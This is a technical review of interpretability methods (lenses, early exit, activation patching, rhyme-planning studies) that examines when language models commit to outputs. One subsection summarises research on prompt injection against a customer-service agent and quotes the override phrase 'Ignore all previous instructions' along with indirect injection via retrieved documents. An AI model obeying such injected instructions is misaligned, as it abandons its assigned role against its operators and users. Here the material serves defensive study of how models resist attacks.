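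Later layers sometimes replace a leading prediction with a worse one. Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which the worked examples in the prompt carry wrong labels. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the answers that the tuned lens read from an intermediate layer were well above chance, but accuracy fell to chance by the final layer, after the later layers had taken in the bad examples. An observer who saw only the intermediate layer could not have told that the better answers would be replaced.

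### Stopping at an intermediate layer

Early exit stops the forward pass at some layer and reads the next token from there, skipping the later layers. Engineers developed it to save computation, but it also serves as a behavioural test of commitment, because if a token is settled at layer 20, removing the later layers should not change it. In the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, exiting at layer 10 with the tuned lens gave the same token as the full model almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

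Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, ran the test on newer models with a generous stopping rule. For every token, they ran the whole model, applied its untuned output layer to each intermediate state, and measured how similar the resulting scores were to the final ones. They then output the top token from the earliest layer whose similarity passed a threshold. They call this an oracle because a real system that stopped early would not know the final scores. For each model and task, they picked the threshold that skipped the most layers without lowering accuracy by more than 5%. GSM8K, the second task here, contains school mathematics problems.

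| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K | Early-exit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.26% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, 0.10% means skipping one layer about every 28 tokens. Qwen2-7B is a poor test case on MMLU because its accuracy at full depth was 24%, about the same as random guessing. The last column is a general score that combines similarity to the final layer with the share of layers saved, averaged over all possible exits. Wei and colleagues emphasise the decline in this score, which fell from Llama2 to Llama3 and is lowest for Qwen2. But Qwen3-8B scores almost the same as the much older Llama2-7B, and gpt-oss-20b scores higher than both.

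Training seems to shift computation to later layers. Wei and colleagues compared training checkpoints of Pythia-12B and found that the middle layers resembled the final output less as training went on. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B also converged on its final output at a later layer than the base version did. Larger models, however, generally had more redundant layers.

The oracle's figures show that in Llama3 and Qwen3, the scores as a whole don't look like the final ones until the end, at least through an untuned output layer. This doesn't mean the models choose their tokens in the last layer. The oracle's rule compares the scores of the entire vocabulary, so an intermediate layer can have the right token on top and still fail the threshold because thousands of irrelevant tokens have the wrong scores. A rule that stopped at the saturation layer would skip every later layer without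 ever changing a greedy token, so the oracle's figures are not the upper bound that Wei and colleagues take them for. Wei and colleagues also left methods with specially trained exits out of the oracle test, and a version of Llama3-8B that other researchers had trained for early exit scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the original.

Even a high skip ratio would not have shown that the later layers are idle, because the early exit changes only the readout at the current position. The oracle still runs the full model at every step, so attention can use the later-layer states of all earlier tokens. At the word "play", for example, the later layers might add nothing to the prediction of the next word but still compute something that the model uses fifty tokens later.

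### How a poor readout delays the date

*SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to tell whether a model reaches its answer only in late layers or reaches it earlier, before the answer can be read out. The method applies to questions with a one-token answer, such as a letter or "yes". It runs the full prompt up to layer *l*, then keeps only the states at the start token and the last prompt token, from which the model produces its answer. The remaining layers process only these two states.

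Removing the text makes the result informative because the layers above *l* can no longer attend to the question or the options. The start token contains no information about either, since it comes before the prompt and attention only runs backwards. Any information about the question that the upper layers use must therefore already be in the state at the last position.

On school science questions, the 32-layer LLaMA-7B did better than chance when the text was removed from layer 14 onward, and matched its full accuracy when the text was removed from layer 18 onward. The logit lens's accuracy only began to rise at layer 21 and did not catch up until layer 28. The gap was starker on yes-or-no questions, where at layer 16 the two-token method was right 84.9% of the time and a direct reading through the output layer 0.0%. Random answers would get about half of these questions right, so the top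 token at that layer was presumably neither "yes" nor "no". Dating the answer with the logit lens would therefore place it several layers after the last position had received all the information it needed.

The advantage is smaller but still present in newer models. With the cut at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the science questions was 14.8 points higher than with the logit lens, and at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B it was 39.6 points higher. Ma and colleagues had fine-tuned all of these models on the tasks, which may make the answers form earlier. They also tested LLaMA-7B and its offshoot Vicuna-7B without that fine-tuning, and their method still beat the other readouts at most layers.

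Wei and colleagues read the intermediate layers through the same untuned output layer that failed here, so the readout probably explains some of the lateness behind their near-zero skip ratios. But the two-token method does not show that a model could do without its upper layers, because it runs all of them. At layer 18, the last position of LLaMA-7B may hold a finished answer in a format that the output layer cannot use. It may equally hold the question and options in condensed form, with the choice still to be made, as in the two-phase account of Gupta and colleagues. Accuracy after the cut would be the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

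The newer models also include a clear case of late layers changing the answer. On the yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 71.9% at layer 29, read with the plain logit lens, to 63.0% at full depth. This drop means the last three layers replaced the leading answer on at least 8.9% of the questions.

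## Replacing the internal state layer by layer

Lenses and early exits show what a procedure can extract from a layer. An activation-patching sweep instead replaces the state at each layer in turn and records how much the output changes. Plotting that change by layer gives more direct evidence than any lens about when an action forms, but the curve is easy to misread at both the earliest and the latest layers.

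### A sweep, step by step

Take the song request in non-thinking mode, where the first token of the response settles whether Qwen3-4B calls `set_volume`. A sweep needs a second prompt that leads to the other action, such as "turn it down" with the same tool list. It then has four steps:

1. In the donor run, the model processes "turn it down" and is about to call the tool. The researcher saves the residual stream at the last prompt position after every layer.
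2. In the recipient run, the model processes "play baby Shark" and is about to reply in words.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "play baby Shark" again, but after layer *l* the researcher overwrites the state at the last position with the donor's state from the same layer. The remaining layers run as usual.
4. The researcher repeats the patched run for every layer and, if the two prompts line up token by token, for other positions.

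Let D be the score of the tool-call marker minus the score of the first word of an ordinary reply. The normalised effect of a patch at layer *l* is

E(*l*) = (D_patched(*l*) − D_recipient) / (D_donor − D_recipient)

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses this scale, where 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully reproduced the donor's preference. Suppose D is 5 in the donor run and −3 in the recipient run, a gap of 8. If a patch at layer 22 brings D to 1, its effect is (1 + 3) / 8 = 0.5. The rest of this invented sweep might look as follows, where the probability is the call's share of the two options' combined probability.

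| Patched layer | D | Effect | Probability of call | Effect of a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3.0 | 0.00 | 0.05 | |
| 8 | −2.9 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 16 | −2.6 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 20 | −1.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 22 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 24 | 4.2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 36 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The choice of measure changes the shape of the curve. Between layers 20 and 22, the probability of a call jumps by more than half, although the effect rises less there than between layers 22 and 24. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer score differences because layers add to scores, and adding 2 to a score can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Counting flips is even cruder because the flip point also depends on where the recipient started. In the example,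 the top token flips once the effect passes 3/8, but it would flip at 1/6 if the recipient had started at D = −1.

Score differences can also show an effect when the patch carries nothing about tool calls. A patch that only disrupted the state, so that the model no longer favoured either action, would bring D to 0 and register an effect of 0.375. The control in the last column of the table replaces the donor's contribution with a random vector of the same size, which tests how much of the effect any equally large disturbance at that place would have had. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes the same problem for a vision model. A second useful control is a donor that also ends in a reply, such as "play some jazz", which should leave the action unchanged.

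The donor prompt determines what the sweep can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Using an Italian version of that prompt as the donor locates where the model represents the language, while using "The Louvre is in" locates where it represents the landmark. For the same reason, when Gupta and colleagues patched between film reviews and exam questions, they located a change of task rather than the choice of an answer.

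Some researchers skip the second prompt and add random noise to the key words instead. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, patching the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while swapping in a different subject produced hardly any peak. Across window sizes, the noise peaks were two to five times as high. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on real text, which would make part of the peak a product of the method.

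### What the curve can show

A full patch at the last position must succeed at the top layer, so we learn nothing from finding that its influence over the action "peaks late". The useful result is the layer where that influence begins to rise, which in the example is somewhere between layers 16 and 20.

Even the rise does not show which layer is responsible for the tool call, because a donor state carries everything that the lower layers computed in the donor run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring that neuron alone restores the answer, although it performed only the last step. Similarly, an effect of 0.9 at layer 24 means that nearly everything needed for the tool call has reached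 the last position by then, but layer 24 itself may have added nothing.

A flat left end is harder to interpret because it has two possible explanations. The one Lincroft and colleagues give non-experts is that if the output does not change, the relevant information was somewhere else. This is often correct. At layer 8, most of what distinguishes the two requests is probably still at the words of the request, so the donor's last position contains little of it. The other explanation is that the patch did transfer the relevant information, but the upper layers overwrote it. Those layers can still attend to "play baby Shark" in the patched run, which may cancel the donor's effect towards a call.

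A third possibility is that another part of the network does the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. If either A *or* B is enough to produce an action, breaking A alone changes nothing, but restoring A in a run where both are broken brings the action back. If the action needs both A *and* B, breaking either one stops it, but restoring only one in a run where both are broken doesn't bring it back. A sweep that only breaks parts will miss the first arrangement, and a sweep that only restores them will miss the second.

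*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found that single-layer patches had an average effect of about zero at every depth of LLaMA-2 13B. It rightly does not conclude that the computation must be spread over many components. A complete patch at the position that produces the answer would have to show an effect by the last layer, so a curve that stays flat throughout is weak evidence about where the computation happens. The paper also discards its results for another model, StableLM, as coming from an invalid patch, partly because recovery exceeded 1, which should not happen.

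A successful patch can also mislead. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of a state can change behaviour through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, and Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice. Copying a complete state from a real run reduces the risk, but it still combines a donor's last position with a recipient's prompt, which no ordinary run does.

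### When a model obeys an injected instruction

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, applied the method to prompt injection, an attack that puts instructions to abandon the assigned role into the model's input. They made Qwen3-4B a customer-service agent for a fictional company and sent it 300 queries: direct attacks such as "Ignore all previous instructions", attacks hidden in stories, and harmless questions. They averaged the last-position states from runs where the model resisted, substituted this average into runs where it had complied, and counted how often it then resisted.

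This flip rate was 3.6% at layer 1 and 15.5% at layer 16. It rose sharply from layer 19, reached 90.5% at layer 24 in the detailed breakdown, and stayed above 85% at the higher layers listed. A probe could tell attacks from harmless queries with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. Wen and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the model distinguishes attacks in its early layers but settles on an action only in later ones.

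The two curves measure different things, however. The probe detects an attack, while layer 19 is where patching starts to control whether the model obeys. The model resisted most attacks, so detecting one early doesn't show that the state already contained the outcome. Wen and colleagues call the late layers a "bottleneck", which is also too strong, because a full patch at the last position would normally keep working at every later layer. The informative result is the layer where patching starts to work, and it fits the tool-call experiment of Gong and colleagues, in which a replacement at layer 24 of a different 36-layer Qwen3 model was also enough to switch the action.

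Wen and colleagues then tested whether layer 24 computes the outcome by replacing only its attention output, and then only its MLP output. Each replacement flipped 21.4% of the runs, while replacing the complete state flipped 90.5%. Most of the signal must therefore have been in the residual stream when it entered the layer, so they describe layer 24 as a relay. This is an example of the "Nobel Peace" problem in a real model, since the layer with the largest effect mostly passes on what earlier layers built.

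Their best control uses prompts that the model complied with in some samples and resisted in others. Without a patch, the model resisted with a probability of 0.57. The table shows the effects of different donors at layer 24.

| State pasted in at layer 24 | Probability of resisting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Average of resisting runs | 0.93 |
| Resisting run with matching content | 0.87 |
| Average of complying runs | 0.54 |
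| Random vector of the same size | 0.15 |

Up to layer 16, no donor moved the probability by more than 0.09. The contrast between resisting and complying donors makes it unlikely that just any large disturbance would have had the same effect. However, the random vector also had a substantial effect. It may have garbled the replies, leaving none of the phrases that the keyword-based labelling counts as refusals. The state at the last prompt position is identical in every sample, so for these prompts no layer had determined the outcome before the first token was drawn.

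The pattern was broadly the same in four other models, with up to 32 billion parameters. None showed meaningful influence before 44% of its depth, and influence peaked between 63% and 91%.

The effect was much smaller on more varied attacks. On two public collections, the flip rate peaked at 12.2% (11 of 90 runs), again at layer 24. The layers above it flipped 9 runs each, so only two runs separate them from the peak. The difference from the lower half of the network, where at most 3 runs flipped, is better supported. A patch at layer 36 would always succeed with a single donor run and a one-token outcome. Here it failed nine times out of ten, presumably because an average over very different refusals resembles none of them, and because the first token of a reply doesn't always determine whether the model goes on to obey.

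The results for indirect injection, where the malicious instruction sits in a retrieved document, are weaker still. Replacing the state at layer 36 with the average of resisting runs flipped 43.3% of 150 runs, the same rate as a random vector. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the donor, since averaging over 300 topics obscures the contrast between obeying and resisting. When they applied a donor from the direct attacks to 44 runs from a separate indirect set, it flipped 95.5% of them at layer 24, compared with 15.9% for that set's own average. The explanation is plausible, but it means a low flip rate can reflect a bad donor as easily as an absent signal.

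The method did worst in multi-step tool use and with reasoning on, the settings that matter most for agents. When Mistral-7B used tools over several steps, a patch at a single position never did better than a random vector at the same layer. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B's best flip rate was 21%, at layer 31. In that setting, the effect of a patch at the last prompt position has to last through the whole reasoning trace before it can change the reply.

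### Decodable early, used late or not at all

Unlike an attack, which is present in the prompt, a conversation partner's expertise is something a model has to infer. Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied this inference in *Encoded Early, Used Late*. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 research-planning dialogues between speakers who ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never mentioned their credentials. Just before the model wrote a speaker's next turn, a probe at layer 8 of 80 could identify which of four levels of expertise the partner had with 79% accuracy. By layer 40, accuracy had fallen close to the 25% expected from guessing.

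The patching test used 48 pairs of dialogues that differ in one speaker's expertise. The difference between the two internal states was added to one of the runs, and a probe at the last layer measured how far the final state had moved towards that of the other run. The normalised effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. Random vectors of the same size produced no comparable rise. The effect climbs throughout the layers between 8 and 36, so the transfer starts before layer 36 and is nearly complete by then.

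This is good evidence that an edit at the most readable layer could not persist through later layers, but poor evidence that the model begins to *act* on its partner's expertise at layer 36. Adding the whole difference between two states is the same as copying the donor's state, so the effect had to approach 1 near the top layer. The measure is also odd, because it relies on a probe for partner expertise at a depth where that expertise was barely decodable. Late patches hardly changed the output either. They replaced about one in three of the five most likely next tokens, but the overall divergence between the patched and unpatched next-token probabilities was around 10⁻⁸, so the replaced tokens presumably had almost no chance of appearing. Okamoto and Sarti call the study, which used one model that also wrote the dialogues, an initial demonstration.

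A small model trained on arithmetic gives a cleaner example of information that is present but unused. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained ten-layer transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The textbook method divides N by Bᴰ, rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing the result by B. Probes recovered the quotient almost perfectly from the states at the token for D, which on its own looks like strong evidence that the model uses this method.

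Darade and Thorat then patched only what the answer positions read from that token. Donors with a different N or B never changed the answer, though they should have if the answer positions were reading the quotient. A donor with a different D switched the output to the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions were therefore reading the digit position from that token, not the quotient. Much of the quotient was decodable even in untrained networks, which suggests that the probes were partly picking up what the architecture does to any input. The digit position was read across several layers, since patching the most sensitive layer alone produced the donor's answer in only 67.63% of cases.

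### One component that carries the outcome

None of these sweeps revealed a single component that carries the action. In *Meltdown*, Plattner, Paischer and colleagues (2026) found such a component in a model that produces shapes instead of text. The model, WaLa, is a diffusion transformer. It starts from random noise and removes it in eight steps to leave a 3D shape, guided by a sparse set of points on an object's surface. Each step runs through 32 blocks of layers, so the activations form a grid of depth against time, much like the layers and tokens of a language model.

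WaLa can fail abruptly. When Plattner and colleagues very slightly shifted the 400 points on a sphere, the output broke from one connected surface into about a hundred fragments. They then copied activations from a healthy run into a broken one, trying all 512 places where the network takes in information about the points. Only the output of the attention unit that reads the points in block 4, copied at the first denoising step, made the shape whole again. A wider scan of 4,864 patches found other places that helped, but these carried the same signal onwards, and none restored the shape as well as the block 4 patch did.

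Healthy and broken runs differ along certain directions in this one output, and removing those directions rescued the shape for every random seed tested. Random changes of the same size, used as a control, failed across thousands of runs. By the last two denoising steps, no single replacement inside a block could rescue the shape any longer.

The reverse patch, which copied the broken run's activation into a healthy run, left the sphere intact. This is what Heimersheim and Nanda call an *or*, because the shape survives if either this component or enough of the rest is healthy. Plattner and colleagues therefore call the component a handle on the failure and not a sufficient cause, and they do not rule out that the commitment is spread more widely. So even the neatest known case of localisation is stronger evidence about how to prevent an outcome than about what produces it. It is also a favourable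 case, since a nearly identical input supplies an ideal donor activation. Such an input is rarely available for requests where a language model chooses between a tool call and a reply.

### Many routes to one fact

Factual recall in language models looks very different from this. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have to process the name in a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" before the model can answer "German".

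The experiments used two kinds of patch. A "lock" copies the name's state at one layer into all higher layers, which stops any further processing of the name. On average, the earliest lock that kept the answer correct was at layer 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. An "isolate" patch lets only selected layers process the name and gives the others the corresponding states from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers weren't needed.

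Hochman and colleagues searched for the smallest sufficient set of layers. One layer was rarely enough, and a third of the sets in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When they allowed the search to run deeper, they found a different sufficient set for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much later, at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the early part of one set also worked with the late part of another.

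The interventions show that the model can use the alternative routes, but not that it does so in an ordinary run. Hochman and colleagues say some of the routes may be left over from training. The depth of the routes also depended on the method. When the skipped layers received an earlier state of the correct name instead of Bill Gates's, the average end point in Llama moved from layer 14 to almost layer 18.

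There may therefore be no single layer at which the model retrieves the fact, and the same could be true of its commitment to the mistaken `set_volume` call. If one group of layers can detect that the tool doesn't play music, and a later group can detect it again from the tool's description, then patching either group alone won't stop the model from refusing. Testing components one at a time would find no layer that matters, although the model needs at least one of the two groups.

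### When later layers compensate

Redundancy hides a component's contribution even more when the rest of the network compensates for the intervention, which researchers call self-repair. In an experiment on GPT-2, switching off the heads that copy a name into the answer led other heads to take over the task. Heimersheim and Nanda report that such backups compensated for about 70% of the loss in a study of what its discoverers named the Hydra effect. At that rate, removing a head that contributes 2 points to the refusal's lead over the tool call would lower the lead by only 0.6, so an experiment that counts flipped actions could easily record no effect.

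Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is often no repair at all. They studied four models that judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that account for slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this core, they turned its signal down gradually. Let λ be the strength of the signal, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite verdict. The contribution E of a component further up then followed a straight line:

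E(λ) = own + γλ

A straight line with a negative γ means that the component was opposing the core all along, in proportion to the core's signal, so weakening the core also weakens the opposition. A backup that switches on only when the core fails would instead stay flat and then jump. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the components with negative slopes counterweights.

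*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both mechanisms exist. Removing ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one after another, made backup heads contribute more, and the heads that normally suppress the answer almost stopped doing so. Either way, the measured importance of a component depends on the state of the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) concludes more generally that a circuit found in an intact model can stop explaining the model as soon as someone disturbs that circuit.

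Patching the complete state at one position avoids part of this problem because it replaces the main components and their backups at that position together, though later layers can still use information from the rest of the prompt. A single commitment layer is therefore a reasonable shorthand for the depth by which the last position contains enough information to produce the action, but in at least some tasks, the model does not decide only at that layer.

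### Finding the layer and changing the action

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layer where patching has its largest effect is also the best layer to edit. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model. For each fact, they added noise to the subject and measured how well each layer's MLP outputs restored the correct answer. They then used an editing method called ROME to change one layer's weights so that the model would give a chosen false answer.

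Where patching located a fact had almost no bearing on where the edit worked. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%. This may be partly because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time, on average, at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for anything else to explain. But the result held for other measures of success and other editing methods. Even for a task that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble the patching experiment, adding the patching results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

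Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. An edit can then override what other layers contribute, wherever the fact is normally stored. Hochman and colleagues offer the related explanation that an edit works if it changes a step the computation has to pass through, whether or not the knowledge is stored there.

These experiments changed the weights of a 2021 model and used short factual prompts. Adding a vector to steer the choice between a call and a reply could behave differently, and Wen and colleagues found that inserting the donor state did work at the layers their sweep had picked out. The evidence supports using the patching curve to narrow down where to look, but a developer who wants to prevent the mistaken call to `set_volume` still has to try the intended change at several layers and measure which one works.

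## Choosing a word before writing the line that leads to it

When a model chooses between a tool call and a reply, the next token shows the choice. In rhyming verse, several words can separate the choice from its result. The second line of a couplet has to make sense and end with a word that rhymes with the last word of the first line. A model could write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. Or it could choose the last word first and write towards it, in which case a single forward pass at the start of the line would influence a word that appears six or eight tokens later.

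### Candidate words at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and under greedy decoding it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To trace where "rabbit" came from, they used a cross-layer transcoder. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a second network that researchers train to reproduce the MLP's output from its input, using a much longer list of units called features, almost all of which are zero on any given token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write the ordinary one-layer version as

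z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

MLP output ≈ W_dec · z + b_dec

Here h is the vector that enters the MLP, z holds the strength of each feature, and each column of W_dec is the vector that one feature adds to the residual stream. Because few features are active at once, many of them each respond to a single recognisable thing, and a researcher can label a feature from the texts that activate it most. In the cross-layer version, a feature is computed from the state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

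The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. It copied the model imperfectly and did not explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Lindsey and colleagues say their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They therefore treat a trace as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the real model.

In the trace for the couplet, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" through features that are active before comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has a different ending and no comparison.

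They then tried "green," a word that the model had no reason to consider. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from a separate poem, testing one token at a time. This changed the probability of the final word only when done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end on the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line leads naturally to its last word, although it no longer rhymes.

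The suppression experiment is better evidence of what Haiku does without intervention, because it removes something the model was already using. The injection experiment shows that a word placed at the line break can shape the line. Neither shows that Haiku had settled on "rabbit" by then, since "habit" was also active and the model may still have had several candidates. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model does not always plan.

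### Knowing the rhyme without choosing the word

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Haiku's weights, so the follow-up work uses open models. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation shapes the words leading up to it so that the later word fits.

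The simplest test checks whether a model plans one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". The two smallest of five Qwen3 models always wrote "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Features for the coming noun were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where the model had failed.

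Planning across a whole line was much weaker. In the larger Qwen3 models, features for the rhyme's sound are active at the end of the first line, but the models write most of the second line with little sign of a target. Other features become active as the second line nears its end, and attention copies the sound information from the first line. Hanna and Ameisen reversed the sound features at the end of the first line and added strongly amplified ones from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% of the time that they ordinarily rhyme.

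That meets the first condition. To test the second, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then let the model finish each while still steering it. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the steered line had done little to prepare for its ending. The researchers did find a few features for specific words that were active slightly before those words appeared, such as one for "night" that was active before "in the night".

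The prompt already determines the required sound, and even a model that improvises needs that sound. A model can therefore carry the sound forward without having chosen a word.

This weakens the broadest claim in the literature. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is universal among them. To steer a model, they averaged its states over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to its state at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in every model. But if that word is "wing", pushing its state towards that of "light" is close to changing the word in the prompt. The rhyme would also change in a model that used the first line's last word only when it reached the end of the second line.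 Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence from a second test. They took lines the models had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had each model supply a new ending. All 23 models supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the words before the ending do make it more likely. However, the test keeps the words immediately before the ending, and a phrase like "bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely whether the model chose that word at the line break or three words before the end.

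In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguished what a probe can decode at the line break from what the model uses. Probes at the line break recovered the coming rhyme word, and the signal grew stronger with model size in all three families they studied. They then replaced one token's states at every layer with states from a first line that had a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line took that rhyme. The table shows results for some of the larger models.

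| Model | States replaced at the last word | States replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information stored at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced the model's activations one layer at a time, replacements at the last word lost most of their effect around layer 30 of 62, where replacements at the line break began to work. Gong and colleagues found the same kind of shift between a verb and the end of a prompt. The rates come from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be noise. Size alone does not explain the gap, since the Llama model is more than twice as big.

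Ma and Rui counted any ending that rhymed with the donor's line, so even Gemma-3-27B may have chosen only a rhyme, and not yet a specific word, when it began to write.

### The replication that had the wrong token

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) at first reported replicating the Haiku result in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt was a four-line poem whose third line ended in "about" and whose last line was cut off before the rhyme, at "And found a hidden passage". Using open cross-layer transcoders, Jacopin suppressed features for the "-out" rhyme and injected one for "around" at each token in turn. In Gemma, the probability of "around" was about 0.00000005 at every position except one, where it rose to 0.457. In Llama, a similar intervention reached 0.777.

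The plot had the same shape as the one for Haiku, and Jacopin called the effective position the planning site. The paper built on this result to give a general account of a pattern it calls "prolepsis", in which a transformer commits early, certain attention heads carry the commitment forward, and no later layer corrects it.

In July 2026 a revised version withdrew the claim about the site. The effective position was the last token of the prompt, whereas in Haiku it was the line break. In further experiments, the line break had no causal effect in either small model. The revision kept the finding that only one position is effective. It also retracted an earlier analysis in which rhyme features had appeared to be active at the last token, because the code had read the model's state from the wrong point within each layer.

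The correction reverses the result's implication about when the model chooses the rhyme. At the line break, the model still has a whole line to write, but at the last token of this prompt the rhyme comes next, so there is nothing left to plan. A model that improvised, choosing the rhyme only when it was about to write it, would show an effect at that token.

A single sharp peak is also weaker evidence of a decision than it looks, because the sweep partly measures where the model's output is easiest to change. In a follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin injected random features in place of the chosen ones. In 25 of 30 draws, the random feature also affected its own favoured word most when injected at the last token, though the effects were far smaller. A vector added at the last token can act on the output directly, while one added earlier can reach it only through attention.

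Jacopin then tested the line break more fairly by ending the prompt there, so that the model had to write the whole fourth line. Injecting "around" in Gemma made it the *first* word of the line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

That failure could come from the choice of features. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a finished line, whereas Jacopin searched for features whose output vectors point at particular words, which favours features that make the model say a word immediately. The last experiment avoided this problem by using no features. It replaced the entire state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the word ending its third line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the replacement and 4 of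 1,260 without it, a difference that chance could explain. The two states differed measurably, so the line break did contain information about the preceding word, but that information had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

This last test covers only Gemma 2 2B, and it could have missed an effect present in fewer than about 1.4% of lines. Jacopin rightly describes planning at the line break as "not recovered" rather than "refuted", because none of these experiments is direct evidence about Haiku. But together with the near-zero rates that Ma and Rui found in most larger models, these experiments show that transformers do not generally choose a rhyme before writing the line.

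### Influence and irreversibility

A successful injection proves that the state at that place influences the outcome and that the outcome could still change there. In the experiment that established the importance of Haiku's line break, "green" replaced "rabbit", so the experiment cannot also show that "rabbit" was irreversible at that point.

The lack of an effect at later tokens also doesn't show that the choice was final by then. The sweep used one intervention, and the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so there was nothing to suppress at other tokens. Changing the text halfway through the line, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", might still have led the model to "habit".

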